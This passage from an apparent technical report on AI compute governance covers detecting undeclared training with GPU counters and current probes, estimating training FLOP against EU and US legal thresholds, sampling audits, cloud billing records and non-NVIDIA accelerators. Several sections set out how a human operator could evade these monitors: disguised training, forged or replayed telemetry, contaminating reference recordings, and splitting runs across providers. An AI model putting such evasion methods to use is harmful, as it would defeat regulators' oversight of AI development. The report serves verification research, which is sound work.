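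The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, collects such readings with NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute and looks for a model size that would fit them but contradict the claim. It was tested with claims 25% above and below the true size, on two consumer cards and the H100. It was also tested on whether it could enforce a maximum size when the operator disguised a larger model.

Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies types of inference with 87–93% accuracy. Telling two models apart is a different and probably harder task than telling training from inference, which is what their own classifier does, so these figures don't show that WAVE is worse.

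WAVE's main disadvantage is that it slows inference. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so one minute of inference would take 13 to 54 minutes. They attribute this to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging kernels rather than for continuous monitoring. An auditor could still use WAVE for short spot checks, but the operator would know when a check was under way and could run the declared model only during the check.

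### Measuring the current from outside

Both methods read counters through software on the host. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a Rogowski coil around the wires that supply power to an H200. Changes in the current induce a voltage in the coil, so it can measure them without cutting into the wires. The coil doesn't respond to a steady current, so it records fluctuations in the current but not the average power.

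Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It recognised training mainly by the optimiser step, which depends more on memory speed than on the tensor cores, so the GPU briefly draws less power and current.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the optimiser's dip raised this to at least 98%. But they added the rule because they had seen the classifier do poorly on this disguise, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how well the method would handle a new one.

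The coil could measure current in more detail than an auditor needs. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled it 10 million times a second, but the classifier worked almost as well with one sample in 256. The extra detail could put confidentiality at risk, because other researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. An operator could reasonably ask the auditor to use a slower sensor.

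Ordinary telemetry can be sensitive too. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers publishing their telemetry on the internet without a password. Anyone could see what hardware about 300 organisations had and how heavily they used it.

### Learning the declared work instead of training

A classifier that has learned to recognize training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. The detector from Kimpson's H200 trial learned only the few declared workloads, so an operator trying to evade it has to make hidden training look like one of them. This should be harder than making it look like something other than training.

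The declared work consisted of two phases of inference, reading prompts ("prefill") and generating answers ("decode"), plus idle time. Kimpson calculated 25 features of the current in each five-second window, such as how much it fluctuates at different frequencies. The detector scores each window by how unusual it is. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of the windows in separate recordings. On the test day, the detector flagged only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

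A continuous monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were unusual, so that single errors would not trigger it. Kimpson inserted short episodes of training into declared inference, and the monitor detected all 188 that were scored, typically three seconds after training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is uncertain because all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The decode recordings are consistent with a rate as high as about six false alarms an hour, and the test day included no declared prefill. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, if each had its own monitor.

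An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it can't distinguish such work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

Kimpson also ran two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on recordings from the same model of GPU. One flagged every window of declared prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Prefill may be mistaken for training because both keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. A classifier that Kimpson trained on the monitored GPU performed nearly as well as the detector of declared work, which suggests that much of the problem comes from using a classifier in conditions it wasn't trained on.

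### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector needs good recordings of the declared work to learn what is normal and to set the threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving out some of that work.

| Work used for learning | Work used for the threshold | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Detects all 188 episodes |
| Decode | Decode | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
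| Decode | Decode, idle | Misses all 188 episodes and raises no false alarms |

The second failure is obvious because the monitor is almost always in alarm when the GPU is idle. The third is more dangerous because an auditor would see no alarms and might conclude that the monitor was working. A detector that has learned only decode scores idle time as unusual, so including idle time in the threshold recordings raises the threshold so far that training no longer exceeds it.

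An operator could cause a similar failure by training while the auditor makes the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one type of hidden training altogether, though it still raised no false alarms.

The auditor therefore has to control what runs during the recordings, perhaps using an attested system image. They should also test the monitor with training they have arranged themselves. In Kimpson's experiment, a working monitor flagged every window of such training, while the monitor in the last row of the table flagged only 0.17%. Testing with ordinary training isn't enough, because the monitor that missed the hidden training after 90 seconds of contamination still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test should also include training that resembles the declared work as closely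 as possible.

One recording session isn't enough either. A detector that Kimpson fitted to about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run. An operator that serves many models to a changing number of users would need far more recordings than Kimpson made, and nobody has measured how many.

### Classifiers that both sides can inspect

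Rahman and Tajdari call the last round of their experiment, in which the evader could study the classifier, a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the operator would instead receive the classifier as part of the agreement, because two states that distrust each other would both have to inspect it before accepting its results.

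This argument is convincing for international agreements, and probably for many domestic rules. A company accused of illegal training would want to know how the classifier reached its result, and an auditor would find it hard to keep the classifier secret through a legal dispute.

Disclosure also affects which of Rahman and Tajdari's results an auditor should use. The 43–87% figure is for a classifier retrained on other disguises from the last round. The version the evader had studied detected between 6% and 100%, depending on the disguise. If the auditor has to disclose every new version, the operator can always study the current one, so the lower figures are more relevant. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had already seen, but this helps only after someone has discovered the disguise.

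The LessWrong post suggests publishing the classifier but keeping the measurement schedule secret, so that an operator can't pause hidden training during the periods the auditor will examine. A secret schedule doesn't protect against a disguise that works all the time, so for that the post relies on physical signals that take a lot of money or time to imitate. The slowdown that Gargiulo and Kulp measured is one example of this burden. It might deter a company that competes on speed, but the post points out that someone planning catastrophic misuse may be willing to spend the money and wait.

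Openness also helps the auditor, because outsiders can look for weaknesses before the operator exploits them. Rahman and Tajdari invite other researchers to attack their classifier for this reason. Kimpson's detector has not been tested in a comparable way, and the hidden run that looked most like declared work was already close to the threshold.

### Forged readings and distant sensors

All the telemetry results assume the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the host could return invented values or replay a recording of inference while the GPU trains a model. Better classifiers can't solve this, because the replayed recording shows real inference. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in the operating system could let an evader forge telemetry, and plans to add separate sensors.

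Telemetry is more trustworthy when a cloud provider monitors customers who don't run the driver. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that would make it usable for monitoring an operator: a way to read the counters that the operator can't alter, a hardware signature on each reading that also prevents replay, and proof that the monitoring program is the agreed one. NVIDIA's attestation reports don't cover these readings.

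An external sensor avoids the problem of forged counters but provides less information. A current probe can't measure a job's memory use or the GPU's clock speed. In both studies, each probe monitored one GPU and missed the power it drew through its slot on the circuit board. An auditor also has to protect the sensors from tampering, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect to require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

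Checking the GPU's reported power against an independent measurement makes crude forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using a smart plug that measured the whole machine's power. ESAIL, a laboratory at Heidelberg University, places a measuring board between the power supply and the computer to separate the GPU's consumption from that of the processor and motherboard. A Rogowski coil alone would be less suitable because it doesn't measure average power.

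A careful operator could still report the true power and falsify the counters that nobody can check from outside, such as memory used. External power measurements are therefore more useful when the auditor can compare them with the work itself. For example, the auditor could replay the declared requests on a trusted GPU of the same type, measure the energy they need and check whether the operator's data centre used more. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that re-running the declared work sharply reduces how much computation an operator could hide at a given power reading.

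## Turning measurements into a figure for compute consumed

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. To find out whether such a law applies to a model, an auditor has to turn chip records, instruction counts and power readings into a total number of operations, and know how far off that total could be.

### Laws with a compute threshold

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (quoted in Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the European Commission's research centre). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.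 The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

In the US, the figure is ten times higher. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition and adds that later training of the model counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, the first of the three laws. This implies that California's threshold is also 10²⁶.

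| Jurisdiction | Threshold | In effect | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models |
| California | 10²⁶ | Since 1 January 2026 | Not required |
| New York | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | Every year from 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million |

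California's date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and New York's from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit checks compliance with the law, and California and New York have no equivalent. Only frontier developers have to commission this audit, so a developer that understated its compute might avoid it.

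The Commission's guidelines let developers choose how to estimate their compute, provided they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An instruction count obtained through a reverse-engineered interface would therefore be acceptable. But neither the guidelines' account of enforcement nor Erben and colleagues' discussion of verification includes an example of a regulator using one. Academics, company researchers and independent developers did the reverse engineering described in earlier sections. Erben and colleagues expect a regulator to compare figures from several sources, and point out that verifying those figures directly would require access to the hardware.

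### Three estimates of the same total

The Commission's guidelines describe one estimate based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model using 200,000 hours of A100 GPU time. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) and a utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

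Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for training language models. Using NVML's "GPU utilization" instead could make the estimate several times too high, because it would often be close to 100% during training.

An auditor with access to the host can instead count matrix instructions and multiply them by the FLOP per instruction, as in the section on reading kernels. Counting every instruction in a run of several months would be impractical, so the auditor can count those in a few randomly chosen training steps and multiply the average by the number of steps. This works because training repeats almost the same step many times.

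The Commission also accepts an estimate that needs no measurements at all. For many language models, training takes approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from three matrix products, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per weight and token. The forward pass computes `y = x @ w`. The backward pass starts with a matrix g, which records how a small change in each entry of y would affect the model's error. It multiplies g by the transpose of w to pass this information to the previous layer, and the transpose of x by g to work out how to change the weights.

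In the 4,096-row example, each of the three products takes 137 billion FLOP, so the total is 412 billion, which equals 6 × 16.8 million weights × 4,096 tokens. If the developer keeps w fixed and trains only other layers, the last product is unnecessary and the factor falls from 6 to 4.

The formula leaves out part of the attention step, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The omission usually makes little difference. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed method. For mixture-of-experts models, P should include only the parameters active for each token.

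Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, and treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The test is weak near a threshold. A developer that declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ would stay within the factor of two and escape the EU's rules for the largest models.

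### A worked audit

Suppose an operator declares that it trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 60 days. The parameter formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate requires the H100's peak rate. The usual figure is 989 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit matrices, and Erben and colleagues put it close to 1,000. An auditor should check NVIDIA's data sheet for the exact version of the chip and confirm that the figure isn't for sparse matrices, which is nominally twice as high. The auditor can also test the figure on their own H100. At 989 TFLOP/s, the 4,096-row matrix product takes at least 139 microseconds, so a faster result would show that the assumed peak is too low.

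| Utilisation | Hardware estimate | Compared with 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.54 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15% lower |
| 40% | 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14% higher |
| 50% | 2.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42% higher |
| 100% | 5.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 185% higher |

The auditor can answer the legal question without knowing the utilisation precisely. The total falls below the EU's threshold only if utilisation was under 19.5%, which would be unusually low. It can't reach the American threshold in 60 days of 16-bit training, even at the chips' full peak rate. With half as many chips, the EU answer would depend on the utilisation, because the estimates at 30%, 40% and 50% utilisation would be 0.77, 1.03 and 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

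The number format can matter more than the utilisation. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the operator had used 8-bit numbers throughout, a utilisation of 40% would mean about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor who can read SASS could determine the format by checking whether the kernels use HGMMA or QGMMA instructions. If the kernels contain the integer instruction IMMA, its operations also count under the Illinois and New York definitions.

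The auditor also needs to know where the utilisation figure came from. Developers often calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by 6P and dividing by the combined peak rate of all the chips. If the operator did this for the declared run, it would report 35.1%, and putting that into the hardware formula gives exactly 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates would agree, but only because both depend on the same declared number of tokens. For an independent check, the utilisation has to come from a measurement such as DCGM's tensor-core counter or an instruction count.

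### What could explain the gap

If such a measurement gives 40%, the chips performed 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than the parameter formula predicts. This is well within the Commission's 30% margin, but it would be enough to train another model with 70 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya counts a model's total training compute among the coarse measures that are insufficient for detecting secret AI development by a rival state.

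The gap may not be real, since an error of 4.9 percentage points in the counter's utilisation reading would account for all of it. The auditor could calibrate the counter by running matrix products of known size on a trusted H100.

Attention may explain part of the gap, if the gap is real. If attention added the same proportion to the FLOP count as it did for Llama 3.1, the expected total would rise to 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gap would shrink by almost half.

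Recomputation could explain the rest of the gap, or even all of it. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter and token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this example. Repeating 42% of it would account for the whole gap. The Commission doesn't require developers to include recomputation in their estimates, so even a perfect instruction count can exceed the legally relevant total.

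Failed runs are another innocent explanation for the gap. If a chip fails, the operator has to reload the last saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and repeat the steps since then. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation during Llama 3's training by only about 1%. Abandoned experiments can take much longer, and the Commission allows developers to leave out exploratory work that only taught them how to train more efficiently. The gap in the example equals 7.3 days of work by the whole cluster.

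Finally, the operator may have trained another model or run undeclared inference. To distinguish this from the other explanations, the auditor can first check whether the extra operations occur inside the declared training steps or outside them.

Suppose each step processes 15 million tokens. The run then has one million steps of about 5.2 seconds, and the parameter formula predicts 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per chip per step. This would take 3.43 billion of Hopper's 64 × 256 × 16 matrix instructions. If all the extra work happens within the steps, the auditor should count about 3.91 billion.

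| Instructions in a declared step | Activity outside the declared steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.91 billion | None | Recomputation, attention or padding |
| About 3.43 billion, plus attention | The same steps again, from a saved checkpoint | Restart after a failure |
| About 3.43 billion, plus attention | Training steps on other weights | Abandoned experiment or undeclared training |
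| About 3.43 billion, plus attention | Kernels that leave the weights unchanged | Evaluation or undeclared inference |

A kernel trace would show recomputation as forward-pass kernels repeated during the backward pass. But the auditor can avoid identifying every cause separately by replaying one declared step on trusted chips with the same settings and counting the instructions. This count includes the attention, padding and recomputation that the declared program needs. If the operator's chips executed more instructions for the same step, they were also running something else.

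An abandoned experiment is harder to distinguish from undeclared training. Both change weights, and a current probe would detect both as training. The operator could provide the checkpoints and data from the supposed experiment, and the auditor could replay a few steps to confirm that it took place as described. But no measurement of the chips can show that the operator deleted every copy of the resulting model.

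The legal total may also include computation that the training chips didn't perform. The Commission wants developers to count the forward passes that produced any training data not available to the public, even if they discarded most of the output. Suppose the operator had used a 200-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and selected the best trillion for training. Generating all 10 trillion would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raised the total to 2.2 × 10²⁵. The operator may have done this work months earlier on other chips, and every instrument would correctly classify it as inference.

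Erben and colleagues recommend leaving synthetic data generation out of the compute figure, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The auditor therefore needs a record of where the training data came from as well as measurements of the training.

### What a sample of chips can show

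An auditor is unlikely to probe all 10,000 chips or trace every host, but measuring a small sample of chips is often enough to estimate average utilisation. If utilisation varies between chips with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of 50 randomly chosen chips will usually be within 1.4 points of the true average. In the example, this is an uncertainty of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, much less than the gap.

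A sample of this size is much worse at finding a small group of chips that do something else. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips are training an undeclared model. By the sampling formula from the section on re-running the work, the chance that 50 random chips include at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The auditor would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance. If the auditor checks 50 chips and finds nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5.8% of the chips are doing undeclared work. That limit is 580 chips, which could perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days at 40% utilisation.

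These calculations assume that the same chips always do the undeclared work and that the operator can't predict which chips the auditor will check. If the operator sees someone attach a probe, it can move the work to another chip. It is therefore better to sample past periods from records the operator can no longer change, such as records whose hashes it sent to the auditor in advance.

With such records, the auditor can sample individual hours of individual chips. The cluster has 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. If undeclared work accounted for the whole gap and filled entire chip-hours, it would occupy 12.2% of them, and 24 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding it. If each check detected undeclared work half the time, the auditor would need about twice as many checks for the same chance.

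As Cankaya points out, an operator that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if the auditor catches it once. This favours the auditor, but only if one failed check is convincing evidence of cheating. A software error or a random bit flip can also cause a mismatch, and an operator could plausibly blame one of these, so the two sides need to agree beforehand how to investigate a failed check.

### Chips missing from the list

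Random sampling works only for chips the auditor knows about. If the operator has another 2,000 H100s in a different building, no sample from the declared 10,000 can include them, and instruments on the declared chips will give the same readings whether or not the others exist. At 40% utilisation, those 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just under five months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. A verifier would check the entries, for example by re-running some of the work. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours aren't enough for a forbidden training run.

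In the example, another run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 7.0 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule it out, the operator would have to account for just over half of the cluster's 14.4 million chip-hours. But a hidden run might be more efficient than the declared one. At 60% utilisation it would take only 4.7 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than two-thirds. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is difficult to make with most methods of classifying workloads, and improvements in algorithms could reduce the compute a hidden run needs.

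An auditor needs evidence from outside the data centre to make the list of chips complete. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips on arrival and install cameras to check that none leave. Small sites matter too, because operators are getting better at training one model across several locations. Scher and Thiergart think even relatively small data centres may need monitoring if a state is trying to evade an agreement.

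Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require chip vendors to disclose large sales, or use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared clusters. A regulator could also estimate the compute used to train a model from its test results, since larger training runs generally produce better models. An unexpectedly good model would justify further questions, but it might simply be the result of a better training method.

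### Joining the records of cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that these providers already record how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they need this for billing. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify these records. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak rate gives an upper limit on the compute of any single job, since a customer may have divided the time among several jobs. Providers can narrow this down by measuring power, network traffic and chip activity.

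Estimates of compute depend heavily on their assumptions. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that many would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶. A regulator that watched only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would miss some that could pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

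A single provider's records may also cover only part of a run. Suppose the operator in the example had rented 10,000 H100s from three providers in turn, for 20 days each. Each provider would have recorded about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although the whole run took 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also report the rate at which a customer uses compute. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so each provider could flag the customer based on this rate, even though the customer left after 20 days.

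A high rate shows only that a customer could have passed the threshold. Calculating the total requires combining the records of all three providers and establishing that they belong to the same customer. The customer could rent through different subsidiaries, much as criminals split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid automatic reports to a financial regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest the kind of checks that banks make on high-risk customers, including finding out who ultimately owns the company.

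Even then, the combined records might describe three separate models. The auditor could ask for a hash of the weights at the start and end of each job, because a run that continues elsewhere has to start from the weights the previous job saved. An operator could make the hashes differ by slightly changing one weight during the transfer. A stricter rule would require the operator to explain every large job that starts from weights with no recorded origin.

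Regulators may not be able to obtain all these records. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or the power to enforce EU law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer support its declaration, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest one from leaving out a provider. If the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, the provider's records are also no more independent than the developer's own.

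## Applying the methods to chips from other makers

The audit in the previous section involved only H100s, and most of the research described so far concerns NVIDIA's GPUs. How well the procedure works on another accelerator depends on what its maker publishes and on whether outsiders can get the chip.

| Chip | Native instruction set | Reading compiled code | Kernel driver | Firmware | Counters | Access for outsiders |
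|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Names only; full documentation for PTX | Disassembler | Open | Closed, signed | Documented | Buy or rent |
| AMD GPUs | Manuals and machine-readable files | Decoder | Open | Closed; overview of one scheduler | — | Buy or rent |
| Google TPU | Outline in papers | Compiler can print its output | — | — | Timing of each kernel | Rent |
| Amazon Trainium | Available through a kernel language | — | — | — | Power, throttling, profiles | Rent |
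| Huawei Ascend | Virtual instruction set only | — | — | — | — | Mainly in China |
| Apple Neural Engine | None | None | Closed | Closed | Power estimates | Buy a recent Mac |

A dash means that the documentation discussed below doesn't settle the point, not that the maker publishes nothing.

### AMD's published instruction set

AMD publishes its instruction encodings, which researchers had to recover for NVIDIA's chips. Its XML files list the instructions, bit patterns, operands and data formats of every generation of its data-centre accelerators from the MI100 to the MI350, and of its consumer graphics cards. AMD also provides a decoder that reads these files. Ben-Moshe and Kabylkas show how to use it on an MI300 instruction in *Decoding instructions with the machine-readable AMD GPU ISA specifications*. The decoder can also decode whole kernels.

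An auditor can often start before a chip is on sale. AMD adds new instructions to the open-source compiler framework LLVM so that software works at launch. Chips and Cheese's *Examining AMD's RDNA 4 Changes in LLVM* (2024) used these additions to preview a generation that AMD was still developing. Chips and Cheese's later *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* found that each wave, AMD's equivalent of a warp, can address 1,024 vector registers on the chips it examined. Earlier data-centre generations allowed 512, half of which only the matrix units could use.

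Launches should also be easier to trace on AMD's GPUs. AMD's *ROCm Code Object Format* documents the ELF files that hold compiled kernels and the queues through which programs launch them. A program writes a packet into a queue in its own memory, so a log of system calls would probably miss the launch, as it does on NVIDIA's GPUs. But an auditor who captures the packet can look up its format, whereas Yan and colleagues did not decode the launch descriptor when they traced an NVIDIA GPU. The auditor can also add logging to AMD's open Linux driver. According to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes RDNA 3.5 ISA Documentation*, the driver's source code has replaced AMD's detailed hardware manuals for most purposes.

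The firmware is harder to examine. In May 2024, AMD described the Micro Engine Scheduler, the firmware that schedules graphics and compute work on its RDNA 3 consumer cards. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* gives the document's length as 54 pages, and AMD calls it an introduction rather than a programming guide. At the time, OC3D expected AMD to release the source code eventually, according to its article *AMD publishes RDNA 3 Micro Engine Scheduler “MES” firmware documentation for developers*. An auditor can't learn what a data-centre accelerator's firmware does from an overview of a consumer card's scheduler, and so would have to trust that firmware, as with NVIDIA's.

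AMD's openness therefore saves work on decoding instructions, reading kernels and tracing launches. It doesn't help against an operator who falsifies the records, and it may help that operator, who can use the published packet format to launch a hidden kernel without AMD's usual software. The manuals also don't replace experiments on how AMD's matrix units round.

### Google's TPU

A TPU executes very long instruction words, or bundles, each of which controls several units at once. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google employees, reports that a bundle had 322 bits on the TPU v2 of 2017. Google has widened the bundle every generation as the chips gained more units, and on Ironwood, the 2025 model, it is more than 50% wider than on the TPU v2. The paper calls compatibility with older binaries "superfluous".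 An encoding recovered from one TPU would therefore probably help little with the next, whereas NVIDIA has kept its 128-bit instruction format since Volta.

In *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme read a TPU's machine code without recovering the encoding. He rented a TPU v6e for less than a dollar and set undocumented options that make Google's closed compiler print each stage of its work. His test program was eight lines of JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, and computed two matrix products with two normalisation steps between them. The compiler produced five kernels totalling 250 bundles, and a 174-bundle main program that calls the kernels and moves their data.

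Much of the output is readable. `vmatpush` loads weights into the matrix unit, `vmatmul` multiplies, and `vpop` collects the results. The input matrices contain 32-bit numbers, but the matrix instructions have the suffix `bf16`, which means the chip multiplies in a 16-bit format. An auditor who read only the JAX code could easily assume the wrong format and therefore the wrong peak rate.

The auditor can get the size of each matrix product from an earlier stage of the output. The first is a 16 by 64 matrix times a 64 by 64 matrix, which takes 2 × 16 × 64 × 64 = 131,072 FLOP. Each matrix unit on this TPU has 256 rows and 256 columns, so the 64 by 64 weight matrix fills only a sixteenth of a unit. The gap between the arithmetic a product needs and the arithmetic the unit performs can therefore be much larger than in the GPU padding example.

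The main limitation is that the compiler prints this text only while compiling, so it can't translate a binary captured from an operator's TPU. An auditor would need the declared source code and the same compiler version to compile the program and compare the result with the operator's binary. A researcher might also match the printed bundles with the compiled bits and apply the methods that worked for NVIDIA, but Toulme didn't try this.

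TPUs seem well suited to exact replay. Jouppi and colleagues list "strict deterministic repeatability" among the features that make Google's training systems dependable, because it helps engineers test them and detect failures. But a replay needs hardware that the auditor trusts. Anyone can rent a TPU from Google's cloud, which is adequate for auditing another company. If Google is the operator, the auditor would be repeating the work on Google's machines. A software emulator would avoid this, but someone would first have to work out exactly how TPUs round their results.

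Ironwood also runs some operations that aren't in the program. To find faulty chips, a unit on the chip randomly selects vector operations and repeats them in otherwise idle parts of later bundles. A count based on the program would miss these repeats, but they hardly affect the FLOP total because they don't use the matrix units.

Estimating total compute doesn't require machine code. According to Jouppi and colleagues, a full Ironwood system has 9,216 chips, each with a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the system would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

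*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that Google will reportedly split its eighth generation of TPUs into separate chips for training and inference, which may also give auditors a simple clue to what a TPU is for. A large training run would be less likely in a data centre with only the inference version, though an auditor would have to test how well that version can train.

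### Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend

Amazon lets outside programmers use many of Trainium's instructions directly through the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based language. In April 2026, its cloud division AWS (2026) released a stable version with visible source code for all of NKI's functions and a simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary CPU. An auditor can therefore learn what an instruction is supposed to do without a Trainium chip. The auditor still has to test on hardware whether the chip does the same, down to the last bit.

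NKI also reveals differences between generations. In May, AWS added an instruction called `activate2` that is specific to Trainium3. NKI may not reveal how instructions are encoded in a NEFF, the file that holds a compiled Trainium program, but its compiler might. In December 2025, AWS (2025) announced an open-source NKI compiler, initially as a private beta that users had to request access to. If its source extends down to the machine code, it could do for Trainium what LLVM does for AMD's chips.

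Frequent software changes make binaries and results harder to compare. In July 2026, AWS made a redesigned code generator the default for Trainium2 and Trainium3, so the same model would probably compile to different machine code before and after the change. In October, it changed the default 8-bit format of a matrix kernel in its library and warned that this alters the results without raising an error. An auditor who replayed older work with the new default could get different results and wrongly accuse an honest operator.

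The same releases improved Trainium's telemetry. The driver now reports live power use for each die and how much each core is throttled. However, the October release moved most of the files that monitoring tools use to read the driver's data, so a routine update might have broken an auditor's tool.

Huawei's approach is closer to NVIDIA's PTX. PTO ISA's *Parallel Tile Operation ISA* defines a virtual instruction set, PTO, for several generations of Ascend chips. According to PTO ISA's *Goals*, programmers need a stable language because the hardware changes between generations. The code is public in Ascend CANN's *pto-isa*, and slides from Huawei (2026) link to other public repositories for running PyTorch on Ascend. But PTO ISA's *Scope And Boundaries* explicitly excludes the binary encodings of the native instructions.

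Operations are easy to count in PTO programs. Instructions work on tiles, which are small blocks of a matrix. The program specifies each tile's dimensions and which part of the tile contains meaningful data, so an auditor could separate the required arithmetic from padding. Both the Ascend 910C and the newer 950 run matrix instructions in hardware, but the 910C has to emulate PTO's vector instructions, so one vector instruction in the program may become many on the chip.

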